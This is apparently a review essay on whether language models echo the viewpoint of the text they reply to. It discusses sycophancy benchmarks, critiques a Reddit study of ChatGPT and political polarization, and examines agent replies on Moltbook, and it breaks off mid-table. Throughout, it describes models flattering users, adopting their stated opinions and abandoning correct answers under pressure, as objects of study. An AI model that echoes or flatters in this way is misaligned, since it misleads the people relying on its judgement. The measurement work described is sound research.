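# Do Language Models Echo the Viewpoint of the Text They Answer? Evidence from Replies to People and to Other AI Systems

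## What it means for a model to echo a viewpoint, and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes new text in response to the text it receives, called the prompt. The prompt may be a question, an instruction, a pasted Reddit post, or a message from another program. Developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kinds of answer they prefer.

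A text's stance is its position on a stated proposition, such as "governments should ban single-use plastics". It can be for, against, neutral, or somewhere in between. Echoing is a shift in a reply's stance towards that of the original message (the post, prompt or other message it answers), compared with what the same replier would otherwise have said.

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) reported this kind of echoing in Reddit replies that people posted under their own accounts but probably wrote with a model's help. If the habit is common, it could matter for both ideological polarization (growing distance between the political positions of two camps) and affective polarization (growing hostility between the camps, however far apart their positions are).

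Echoing overlaps with sycophancy, a much more heavily studied behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides a common definition of sycophancy, the tendency to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users". This definition includes flattery, which need not involve any change of position. It also requires a judgement about what counts as excessive, whereas echoing requires only a message and a measurable shift. Sycophantic answers can also be factually correct, as Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding*, so counting errors will not find them all. The nearest term in the sycophancy literature is probably "perspective sycophancy", which Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) use in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* to mean the extent to which a model reflects its user's viewpoint,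 as distinct from being overly affirmative.

### Comparing replies to opposite messages

A single reply cannot establish echoing. A model that answers a post in favour of a plastics ban with a comment in favour of the ban may have followed the post, or it may favour such bans whatever the post says. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking the same model the same question after original messages that take opposite sides.

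Suppose that judges score each reply from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for). Let s(+) be the mean stance of replies to a supporting message and s(−) the mean stance of replies to an opposing one. Then:

- echo effect = s(+) − s(−)
- lean = (s(+) + s(−)) / 2

If the replies average +1.0 after the supporting message and −0.4 after the opposing one, the echo effect is 1.4 and the lean is +0.3. The replies are mildly in favour of the ban overall, but they shift by more than a third of the scale depending on which message the model has just read. If the replies averaged +1.0 after both messages, there would be a lean but no echo effect.

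The lean is a midpoint, so it may differ from what the model writes when nobody has expressed a view. If a neutral message in the same example drew replies of +0.9, nearly all of the movement would come from the opposing message, and the supporting message would add almost nothing. A neutral condition is easy to add and shows how much each message moves the replies.

Simple agreement rates, which are common in this literature, do not separate lean from echo. If a model gives everybody the same view and nine users in ten already hold it, the model agrees with 90% of users without echoing anyone. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that GPT-5.4-mini matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of opinion questions, and 54.8% of the time when instructed to put accuracy above agreement. The drop is more informative than either figure because the questions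 and the stated views stayed the same.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (standard test) of how far models protect a user's self-image. It includes pairs of stories that describe the same personal conflict from opposite sides. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong cannot be expressing a settled view of the conflict.

The closest published relative of the echo effect is the Pander Score, which Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, computed for 18 models on 349 propositions. They had other models write 32 prompts about each proposition, ranging from sceptical to credulous. Two AI judges then estimated how much confidence in the proposition each prompt expressed (v) and how much each reply expressed (c), by asking what odds the writer would regard as a fair bet. For each proposition they fitted the line

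logit(c) = α + β · logit(v),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which a move from 95% to 99% counts for much more than a move from 50% to 55%. The intercept α is the support a model expresses to a user who sounds exactly undecided, so it does the work of the lean. The slope β is the echo, and the Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100.

Unlike the echo effect, a slope divides the change in the replies by the change in the messages. In the plastics example, if the two messages were at +2 and −2, the replies moved 1.4 points for a 4-point difference, a slope of 0.35. In ordinary conversation, the flagship models ranged from about zero, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 28, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The judges placed the average sceptical prompt at 19% confidence and the average credulous prompt at 78%. For a proposition on which the replies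 centre on even odds, a score of 28 means that the model's expressed confidence rises from roughly 41% to roughly 59% between those two prompts, a real shift but much smaller than the difference between the prompts themselves.

### Vocabulary, politeness, instructions and good reasons

Several other behaviours can be mistaken for echoing. The most mechanical is repeating the message's vocabulary. American opponents of the estate tax call it the "death tax", and a reply stating that "the death tax touches very few families and Congress should keep it" borrows the phrase while rejecting the position. A measure of stance therefore has to be based on what the reply asserts. This is a concern for the slant score used by Wang and colleagues, which is based on how often members of Congress from each side use particular words and phrases.

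Politeness is also separate from agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting a position from evaluating it warmly, and counts only the first as agreement. A reply can thank the writer for a thoughtful post and then contradict every sentence of it. The distinction seems to hold inside the models as well. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise have separable internal representations, and that researchers can increase or decrease either one independently.

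Obedience can also be mistaken for echoing. If a user asks for a speech in favour of the plastics ban and gets one, the speech doesn't show whether the model echoes. Botas and colleagues therefore scored instructions separately from conversation, and kept only instructions where both judges were at least 90% certain that the truth of the claim mattered. Even so, every model scored higher on instructions. The flagship models scored from 17 to 70 on them, and Claude Fable 5 rose from about zero in conversation to 19. Obedience is harder to separate from echoing in replies posted on a public forum, because researchers see the comment but not the prompt. An LLM-assisted reply may agree with a post because the model echoed it or because a person asked the model to be supportive.

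Echoing is hardest to distinguish from a change of mind for a good reason, because a model, like a person, should move towards a strong argument. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose judging such a move by the support available when the model answers, whether or not the new answer is right. They took factual questions that models answered correctly, added a claim endorsing a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed credible outside sources far more often than they followed the user, but they gave an unsupported claim from the user more weight than the same claim from a neutral third party.

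A comparison of two Anthropic models shows how a sycophancy score can mislead. The suggestion put to the model was correct for half of the questions in this comparison. Claude Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet, so some of Opus's apparent independence is reluctance to revise its answers.

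Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions as well as whether it resists wrong ones. The SycoDrift test in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels the validity of each user claim, so that a grader can tell warranted agreement from agreement where the user needed correcting. Political questions often have no agreed right answer, however. Ye and colleagues describe one proposal, which is to compare the model's shift with that of an ideal reasoner who has seen the same evidence, but people could still dispute what that reasoner would conclude. The paired comparison is a simpler way to avoid this problem, provided that the two messages express opposite attitudes and supply no evidence. Botas and colleagues wrote their prompts this way and discarded any in which either of two AI judges found substantive new evidence.

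### Who wrote the message, and who wrote the reply

Either text in an exchange can come from a person or from a model, which gives four pairings.

| Original message | Reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | One Reddit user answers another unaided |
| Human | AI | A chatbot answers its user, or a person posts an LLM-assisted reply to another person's post |
| AI | Human | A person answers a post that a model wrote |
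| AI | AI | Two AI agents negotiate, or a person posts an LLM-assisted reply to a post that a model wrote |

An AI-to-human exchange is one in which a model writes, or helps to write, a reply to text by a person. In a chatbot conversation, the person who wrote the message also gives the instructions and reads the answer. But when someone uses a model to answer a stranger's post, the user gives the instructions and the stranger wrote the post. The two may disagree, so a model that sides with its user could oppose the post. Evidence from chatbots therefore does not necessarily apply to comment threads.

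In an AI-to-AI exchange, a model writes or helps to write a reply to text written by a model. Many of these exchanges involve agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with some independence. Two other behaviours in these exchanges differ from echoing a viewpoint. In role mirroring, an agent drops its assigned role and takes on its conversation partner's role, as when an agent acting as a customer starts to behave like the seller. Researchers at Salesforce call this "echoing", but it concerns roles and need not involve a stance. In conformity, a model adopts the opinion held by most of the other participants it can see. This requires a group, whereas a model can echo the viewpoint of a single message.

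The pairings with human replies serve as baselines, because people also accommodate one another and some posts are easier to agree with than others. If LLM-assisted replies lean towards posts that models wrote, comparing them with human replies shows whether unaided people lean towards the same posts.

### Whether sycophancy tests measure sycophancy

Most of the evidence on echoing comes from studies of sycophancy, and researchers dispute how well those studies measure it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identified five ways of testing for sycophancy, each of which misses something different.

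| Approach | Procedure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | Give the user an identity ("I am a 38-year-old PhD candidate") and see whether answers adjust to it | May confuse sycophancy with personalization |
| Direct questioning | Ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | Reduces agreement to yes or no; resembles an ordinary robustness test |
| Keyword misdirection | Put misleading terms into a query | Unlike real use; also resembles a robustness test |
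| Visual misdirection | Pair an image with a false statement about it | Several phenomena interfere at once |
| LLM-based evaluation | Have a second model label or score the answers | Imports the judge's own biases |

Their main objection is that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The word implies an effort to win approval, and a test without people provides little evidence of that. They recommend a plainer label, such as "response alignment", for studies without human judgements of sycophancy. The objection is fair, but it applies less to claims about echoing, which concern only the relation between two texts.

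The review by Ye and colleagues suggests that the tests measure different behaviours. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 examined explicit agreement with a user's checkable error, and 30 examined explicit adoption of the user's opinion on a contestable matter. Only 16 examined implicit adoption of the user's opinion, in which the model selects evidence, hedges or omits alternatives in the user's favour without endorsing anything. A political reply can easily echo a viewpoint in this way, and a classifier that looks for an outright "for" or "against" would miss it.

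Different tests of sycophancy can rank the same model very differently. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranks Gemini as the least. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Averaging over all the experts raised it to 0.960. The experts as a group therefore order the behaviours consistently, even though individual researchers differ noticeably on what counts as sycophancy.

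Small details of wording can also produce a result. SycEval had reported that models give in more often when an objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the milder early objections named a specific alternative answer and the milder late ones did not, so they wrote a late version that did. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, and once both objections named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five model conditions. Moving an instruction about answer format from the objection into the question increased giving in by 19.0 points on one model and reduced it by 7.8 on another, with the same 36 questions. These were small open models, so the effect sizes may not transfer to commercial ones. Measuring the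 echo effect requires the same control over wording, since s(+) − s(−) isolates stance only if the two messages match in everything else.

Researchers have since started to supply the human judgements that Batzner and colleagues found missing. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Only uncritical agreement is close to echoing. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that AI raters ranked five levels of validation in the same order as human raters but were calibrated differently.

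Naveed and Fain compared benchmark results with the reactions of 398 people who discussed policy or revised emails with the same versions of a model. Under repeated challenge on factual questions, the default version kept 59.6% accuracy and a version instructed to be strongly sycophantic kept 8.7%. Users' ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two. Users may therefore not notice a difference that is large on a benchmark. This does not make the benchmark wrong, because users did not rate sycophancy itself and their tasks differed from the benchmark's.

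Measures of echoing also depend on AI judges, which agreed fairly well with people in the validation studies by Botas and colleagues. The judges' scores correlated with the human consensus at 0.77 for replies and 0.83 for prompts. The source of the prompts is a bigger concern. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation when GPT-5.4-mini had written the prompts than when Gemini 3 Flash had, a large difference given that the flagship models span 28 points. The ranking of the models barely changed. An echo effect measured this way is therefore good evidence that one model echoes more than another when both answer the same messages, but much weaker evidence of how much either would echo in ordinary use.

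## Replies on Reddit before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Wang and colleagues at Purdue University, HEC Paris and the University of Pennsylvania studied whether the release changed political argument on Reddit. Their working paper, dated 17 August 2026, covers 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors in r/politics, the site's largest political forum.

They used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change over time in a group exposed to some event and subtracts the change in a group that the event could not have touched. Both groups in this case come from the same forum, a year apart. The ChatGPT year runs from 1 September 2022 to 1 March 2023, and the control year covers the same dates in 2021–22. If comments normally drift in some direction between autumn and winter, the drift should appear in both years, and subtracting one from the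 other removes it. The equation is

slant = β₀ + β₁ · After + β₂ · Treatment + β₃ · (After × Treatment) + γ + ε.

After equals 1 from 30 November onwards in either year, and Treatment equals 1 in the ChatGPT year. Each author has a separate constant, γ, so the estimates describe changes in what the same people wrote. β₃ is the estimated effect of ChatGPT, and ε is the error term.

The team scored each comment's slant by its use of the phrases that most distinguished Democrats from Republicans in the 2021 Congressional Record, the official transcript of the US Congress. Democratic phrases, such as "gun violence", "voting rights act" and "child tax credit", lower the score, while Republican phrases, such as "illegal immigration", "gas prices" and "voter id laws", raise it. An author counts as liberal-leaning if their comments from 1 June to 1 December 2021 averaged below zero, conservative-leaning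 if they averaged above zero, and neutral otherwise.

### The reported effects

After ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning authors each moved towards their own end of the scale, with slant changing by −0.0030 and +0.0026 respectively relative to the control year. Neutral authors barely moved (−0.0003). The scores have a standard deviation of 0.035, so the two larger shifts are 7% to 9% of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues argue that these shifts are still substantial because a change of 0.003 would move a liberal-leaning comment from the middle of its group's distribution into the third most liberal tenth. But scores cluster so tightly around zero that even a tiny change moves a comment past many others.

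Over the same period the tone improved. Hostility fell by about 0.004 in both camps, and toxicity by about 0.002.

To find the source of the polarization, the team paired each reply with the post or comment it answered, which they call the thread. They sorted the pairs into sixteen groups by the two authors' politics (four combinations) and by whether a detector judged each text to be human or LLM-assisted (also four combinations). For each group, they compared the replies' slant with their authors' average slant in the three months before ChatGPT.

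LLM-assisted replies moved towards the slant of the thread in all four partisan pairings. For example, a liberal-leaning author's LLM-assisted replies became more liberal under liberal threads and less liberal under conservative ones. Whether a person or a model had written the thread made little difference. Human replies moved much less, either staying close to their authors' usual slant or leaning weakly towards the thread. The team interprets the shift in LLM-assisted replies as sycophancy, and concludes that ChatGPT polarized the forum through replies and not through more extreme original posts.

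This finding matters most for echoing because it covers replies to both people and models in one dataset. It depends on the slant score and the detector.

### Party vocabulary as a measure of stance

Because the slant score counts phrases, a reply can score as agreeing with a viewpoint when it only borrows a phrase. For example, a reply arguing that gun violence is a mental health problem and that new laws won't fix it scores as liberal. The phrase "federal income tax" appears on both parties' lists.

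News can also move the score. Wang and colleagues found a brief shift to the right in the third week after ChatGPT's release, which they attributed to a congressional committee's referral of Donald Trump for criminal prosecution on 19 December 2022. The Republican list includes "federal law enforcement", and people who welcomed the referral had as much reason to use such phrases as people who objected to it.

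Most comments contain no scored phrase, and the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of the slant score are all zero. A small change in the average can therefore come from a small minority of comments. If comments with a liberal phrase scored −0.1 on average, three more of them in every hundred would produce a shift as large as the one reported for liberal-leaning authors.

The team checked the score against seven machine-learning classifiers of political text, and all seven matched it in direction. The closest match had an R-squared of 0.000986, so that classifier accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in slant (a correlation of 0.03). With almost seven million comments, even a relationship that weak is statistically significant.

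The figure is low partly because the classifiers also perform poorly on short, informal comments, and because the score is usually zero, which leaves little variation to predict. Averages over millions of comments could still reflect a real difference between the camps. But echoing means that a particular reply agrees with a particular post, and the score is a very poor guide to whether it does.

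### Labelling a reply as LLM-assisted

Reddit does not record which comments people wrote with a model's help. Wang and colleagues used an automatic detector to give each comment a "human probability" and labelled the lowest-scoring 30% as LLM-assisted. This method would label 30% of comments as LLM-assisted however many people used a model, even in a set of comments from 2015.

The scores look implausible. The mean human probability is 0.286 and the median is 0.165, although nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT's release. The detector rates nearly three quarters of the comments as more likely machine-written than human. An earlier version of the paper used a human probability of 30% as its cutoff, and more than half of the comments fall below that. The team reports consistent results at 10% and 50%, but changing the cutoff does little to help if the scores do not separate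 human from machine text.

One comment in the paper certainly came from ChatGPT, because its author introduced it as ChatGPT's view of what Republicans should think about the contest for Speaker of the House. Its human probability is 0.13, only slightly below the median. A quarter of the comments score 0.009 or less, so this one may not be in the lowest 30%.

Short texts are hard for any detector to classify, and the median comment in the sample is 21 words long. The Reddit team cites a report on a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 and trained to recognise text from GPT-2, a much earlier model than ChatGPT. Its developers tested it on passages of 510 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It caught about 95% of GPT-2 text, which they considered too low for the detector to be used alone. According to its documentation, the detector may be inaccurate on text from ChatGPT.

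Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran this detector on 59,947 Reddit posts of at least 1,000 characters. It flagged 1.7% of them as AI-generated, and it flagged shorter posts more often than longer ones. When they cut a subset of the posts to 300 words each, the detector flagged those written since 2020 slightly less often than older ones, possibly because text from newer models passes as human. Posts from forums for autistic people had 25% higher odds of being flagged than posts from general forums, and 50% higher odds once all the posts were the same length. Comments chosen for low detector scores may therefore differ from other comments in style and authorship even if people wrote all of them.

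Newer detectors have limits too. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) scored 223,775 comments with two detectors. Fast-DetectGPT could reliably identify only GPT-4o's comments, while the other detector could also identify Claude Sonnet 4's. Both models came out long after the winter of 2022–23.

Studies that set stricter thresholds find far less machine text on Reddit than 30%. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) applied Fast-DetectGPT to about nine million comments of at least 250 tokens, from 51 forums between 2022 and 2024. It counted a comment as machine-written only if the estimated probability was at least 99%. In r/politics the share peaked at 1.28%, in September 2023. Discussion forums had the lowest share of any type, and La Cava and colleagues attributed this to people wanting to express their own views there. The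 threshold misses some machine text, and lowering it to 95% doubled the overall estimate. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a different detector to track Reddit posts. The share it attributed to AI stayed around 1.3% until November 2022, below the detector's false-positive rate, and rose only modestly afterwards.

If 2% of the replies in r/politics that winter were written with a model's help, and the detector placed all of them in its lowest 30%, only about one in fifteen of the replies labelled LLM-assisted would actually be assisted. If the labels on threads were equally unreliable, and independent of those on replies, only about one in 225 of the pairs labelled as a model answering a model would be correctly labelled. The true share of assisted comments is unknown, and could be higher among short comments, which these studies left out or handled less well. If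 the share were 5%, one in six of the replies labelled LLM-assisted would be assisted.

Random mislabelling normally shrinks the difference between two groups. So if only one in fifteen labelled replies is correctly labelled, and the rest resemble ordinary human replies, the correctly labelled ones must lean towards the thread about fifteen times as strongly as the labelled group's average suggests. It seems more likely that the human comments with low detector scores also differ from other human comments.

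The detector label and the slant score could be related even in a forum with no machine-written comments. In the Reddit data, the comments labelled LLM-assisted are longer than the others and have lower perplexity, a measure of how hard the next word is for a language model to predict. A longer comment has more chances to include a scored phrase. Stock phrases such as "affordable care act" are also highly predictable, so a comment that contains them may look more machine-like for that reason alone.

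### Whether the two camps moved apart

The main polarization result does not use the detector, so those problems do not affect it. It has a different problem, which shows up when the paper's published regression coefficients are added, as below, to give each camp's average slant in each period. The interpretation of these sums is an inference that no published critique of the paper appears to have made so far.

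| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Distance between camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 (starting point) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winter 2021–22 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.0058 |
| Autumn 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 | −0.0063 |
| Winter 2022–23, after ChatGPT | +0.0042 | −0.0023 | −0.0065 |

In the ChatGPT year, liberal-leaning authors moved by −0.0001 and conservative-leaning authors by −0.0003, so the distance between the camps hardly changed. Almost all of the movement was in the control year, when liberal-leaning authors became less liberal by 0.0029 and conservative-leaning authors became less conservative by the same amount. The reported polarization comes from comparing the ChatGPT year with a control year in which the camps converged.

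Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this by describing the result as a deviation from the baseline trend, not an absolute divergence. In their interpretation, the camps would have converged again in the winter of 2022–23, but ChatGPT prevented it. That holds only if the camps normally converge every winter, as they did in 2021–22.

The convergence may instead be regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for an extreme measurement to score closer to the average when measured again. If a thousand authors with no political leaning each wrote ten comments in the autumn, a few would happen to mention gun violence and be labeled liberal-leaning, and a few others would mention gas prices and be labeled conservative-leaning. Over the winter, different people would happen to mention these topics, so both groups would average close to zero and appear to have converged, even though nobody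 had changed.

Let an author's measured slant in the selection period be x = θ + e, where θ is the author's lasting tendency and e is chance. Authors with x below zero are more likely to have a negative e, so the average of e in the selected group is below zero. In a later period, e is independent of the selection and averages zero, so the group's mean rises by −E[e | x < 0] even though θ has not changed. The rise is larger when chance makes up more of x, as it does when x is an average of only a few comments.

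In r/politics, the team sorted authors into camps by their comments from June through 1 December 2021. That window covers all of the control year's autumn but none of the other three periods, except the first two days of the control winter. Regression to the mean should therefore pull the camps together once, between the autumn and winter of 2021, and then leave the distance between them roughly constant. The last column of the table shows this pattern. The small differences that remain within each camp look like a general shift in vocabulary, since both camps scored further to the right in autumn 2022 than in the previous winter.

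*Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* notes that matching groups on their earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings but can create it in others by inducing regression to the mean. Sorting authors by their earlier slant and then measuring changes in slant carries a similar risk.

### Occasional and extreme authors

If chance drives the result, it should be strongest among authors who wrote little, because a single phrase can determine whether they are classified as liberal or conservative. Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect among inactive authors, those with fewer than about 20 comments in the classification window. The estimate for liberal-leaning authors was −0.0082 if they were inactive and −0.0022 if they were active. For conservative-leaning authors, it was +0.0072 and +0.0019. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that inactive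 authors were the ones using ChatGPT, but neither inactive group moved by more than 0.0002 within the ChatGPT year. The large estimates come from the control year, when the inactive liberals moved by +0.0084 and the inactive conservatives by −0.0073.

The estimates also grow when the analysis gives occasional authors more weight. The effects are −0.006 and +0.005 when each author counts once a month rather than once per comment, and −0.007 and +0.006 when the most prolific tenth of authors is left out. Authors with the most extreme slants show even larger effects, −0.0146 and +0.0112. Regression to the mean should be greatest for these authors, and they too barely moved in the ChatGPT year.

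The other evidence that inactive authors took up ChatGPT is a change in their writing style. Relative to the control year, their comments became about three words longer and their human probability fell by 0.010. But in the ChatGPT year, the length of their comments changed by less than a fifth of a word, and their human probability rose by 0.007 among liberals and 0.008 among conservatives. The relative changes appear because in the control year their comments became about three words shorter and their human probability rose by more.

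The selection of authors could explain this as well. An occasional commenter joins a camp only by using a scored phrase, and long comments are more likely to contain one. The window therefore captures these authors when their comments are longest, and their later comments are shorter. The reported rise in activity has a similar weakness. Active authors posted 2.6 to 2.7 more comments a month relative to the control year, but in absolute terms they posted fewer after ChatGPT's release than before it, as expected of people selected for unusually high activity.

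### The placebo tests

The paper's main defence is a set of placebo tests that repeat the analysis with false release dates. If the forum had already been polarizing, or if the midterm elections of 8 November 2022 had divided it, the false dates should have produced an effect similar to that of the real date. They did not, and two of the tests produced convergence, which the paper cites as evidence against a pre-existing trend. But regression to the mean would produce the same results, because moving the date also moves the period that overlaps with the classification window.

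| Supposed release date | Period inside the classification window | Expected from regression to the mean | Liberal-leaning | Conservative-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 (real) | Control year, before | Camps diverge | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |
| One year earlier | Treatment year, before | Camps converge | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
| Six months earlier | Control year, after | Camps converge | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
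| Midterm elections | Control year, before and after | Little change | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

In the six-month test, for example, the control year covers the spring and summer of 2021, and the classification window opens on 1 June, just after the false date of 30 May. Authors should look more partisan once the window opens, and they do, by 0.0033 on the liberal side and 0.0018 on the conservative side. In the same months of 2022 they hardly moved, so the analysis reports a convergence in 2022 that did not take place.

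The test with a date one year earlier also adds a third winter, that of 2020–21. If convergence were seasonal, it should appear then too, but neither camp's slant changed by more than 0.0003. That winter was unusual because it included a presidential election and the attack on the Capitol. Still, of the three winters in the data, the camps converged only in the one that followed the classification window.

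Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect week by week. In this design, a break in the week of ChatGPT's release is weaker evidence than usual that the release caused it. The classification window closed on 1 December 2021, one day after the control year's dividing line, so any comparison with the control year should show a break in the same week under either explanation. A break within the ChatGPT year alone would be much stronger evidence, but the summed coefficients suggest that any such break was small.

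ChatGPT may still have affected polarization. The camps may also have actually moved closer in the winter of 2021–22, for example because arguments ended over bills whose names are on the phrase lists. The team could settle much of the question by sorting authors only on their comments from June to August 2021, so that all four periods fall outside the window. Until someone does, regression to the mean is the simpler explanation, since it accounts for all of the main estimate, the larger subgroup effects and the placebo results.

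### The fall in hostility

The civility result holds up better under the same calculation. In the control year, hostility fell by 0.0002 among both liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning authors. In the ChatGPT year, it fell by 0.0041 among the liberal-leaning authors and 0.0045 among the conservative-leaning ones, so the decline came after ChatGPT's release and does not depend on an unusual control year. The team did not select authors for their hostility, so regression to the mean is less likely to explain the decline. The decline is about 3% or 4% of a standard deviation. The fall in toxicity is smaller on that scale and only marginally significant.

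The decline is harder to connect to language models. Hostility fell by a similar amount in replies to allies and to opponents. It fell more among active authors than among inactive ones, although the team believes the inactive authors were more likely to use ChatGPT. It also fell in comments labelled human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite machine-written comments changed the forum's norms and that people adapted. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments in discussion forums express less conflict than human ones, which gives that idea some support. But the norms would have had to change within three months, in a forum where models probably wrote a small share of the comments. Anything else that calmed the forum that winter, including the end of the midterm campaign, would have produced the same broad decline.

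### What carries over to the reply analysis

Most of the criticism of the polarization estimate does not apply to the comparison of replies. That analysis measures replies against their authors' slant in autumn 2022 and does not use the control year, so the convergence of 2021–22 cannot have produced its result.

Regression to the mean does affect this result in another way, because the team used the three months before ChatGPT's release both to assign repliers to a camp and to set the baseline for their later comments. Liberal-leaning repliers should therefore drift to the right afterwards, and conservative-leaning repliers to the left, whatever they are answering. When the replier and the thread's author belong to opposite camps, this drift is in the same direction as echoing and could exaggerate it. The drift works against echoing when they belong to the same camp, so it cannot explain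 why LLM-assisted replies became more partisan in those threads. Human replies are also affected, so comparing them with LLM-assisted replies should remove much of the drift.

All the weaknesses of the slant score apply here. A thread counts as liberal if its author's comments had a liberal average, whatever the thread itself asserts. Replies tend to repeat the vocabulary of what they answer, and a liberal author's thread is more likely to contain Democratic phrases. A person who disputes such a thread may repeat several of those phrases and appear to have moved towards its view. This is more likely in longer replies, and the replies labelled LLM-assisted are longer. The gap between "LLM-assisted" and "human" replies could therefore be largely a gap between long comments that stay on topic and short ones that do not.

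The detector's weaknesses also affect these results, especially the comparison between human and machine threads. If people wrote most of the threads labelled LLM-assisted, replies to them should look much like replies to threads labelled human. The finding that echoing does not depend on who wrote the thread is therefore weak evidence about AI-to-AI exchanges, because an unreliable label could hide a real difference.

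Even accurate labels would not show whether the model or its user chose the stance. Experimenters who write the messages themselves and know that a model produced the answers can avoid these problems. A useful check on the Reddit data would be to apply the same detector and cut-off to replies from the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released. If the lowest-scoring 30% of those replies leaned towards their threads just as strongly, the pattern would come from the way people write.

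## What AI agents do on a social network of their own

Moltbook is a Reddit-style website where AI agents post, comment and vote while the people who set them up watch. It opened in late January 2026, and by 10 March Meta had agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Moltbook has a clear advantage over r/politics for studying echoing because officially only agents can post there, so researchers do not need an unreliable detector to find AI-to-AI exchanges. Researchers can also see how agents answer one another when no experimenter has written the messages.

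Several teams have collected large datasets from the network. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows 148,000 agents for a month. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days.

All three teams found very little conversation on Moltbook. In 85.6% of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. The Moltbook data therefore consist mainly of single replies to posts. These are enough to study echoing but provide little evidence on whether agents' positions drift over a long exchange.

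### The instructions behind a reply

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. The program downloads a checklist from Moltbook at regular intervals, and the agent works through it by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected everything one such agent receives before it writes. Its instructions, tool descriptions and stored notes came to about 25,300 tokens, so a typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8% of the input. Moltbook instructed the agent to "leave thoughtful comments" and respond politely, although the agent's own personality file included an instruction to "push back when it matters". Dube and colleagues argue that this fixed material largely determines what agents write.

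A text's share of the input is a poor measure of its influence, since a one-line question at the end of a long prompt can determine the whole answer. But the instructions could explain apparent agreement without echoing, because an agent that follows a standing request to be polite will sound agreeable whatever position a post takes.

It is unclear how much such requests matter. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files with activity on the site. New agents' activity fell by 88% when the site capped what they could do on their first day. General advice, such as staying on topic, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

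### How often replies agree with the post

At least two teams have coded whether Moltbook comments agree with the posts they answer. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on public debates and social media arguments. It labeled 34.18% of comments as supporting the post, 1.26% as rephrasing it, 0.01% as conflicting with it, and the remaining 64.55% as having no argumentative connection to it.

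Excluding unrelated comments, 96% are supportive, but the classifier probably misses most disagreement. Using a language model as the judge, Feng and colleagues found open antagonism towards another agent in 3.6% of comments, even under posts that were not hostile. Together, the two results would make hostility hundreds of times more common than disagreement, which is unlikely even though the samples differ.

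The large share of unrelated comments is more believable because other teams found something similar. Dube and colleagues classified 47.9% of comments as having little substance, including greetings, advertising and generic responses. A comment that ignores the post cannot echo it, which means much of the traffic on Moltbook doesn't help show whether models echo the viewpoint of the text they answer.

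In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) offer a more careful comparison. They looked for posts that pass judgement on an absent third party, for example by criticising another agent. A language model then coded whether each reply agreed with the judgement, challenged it or did neither. They did the same for PTT, a large Taiwanese forum used by people.

| | PTT (people) | Moltbook (agents) |
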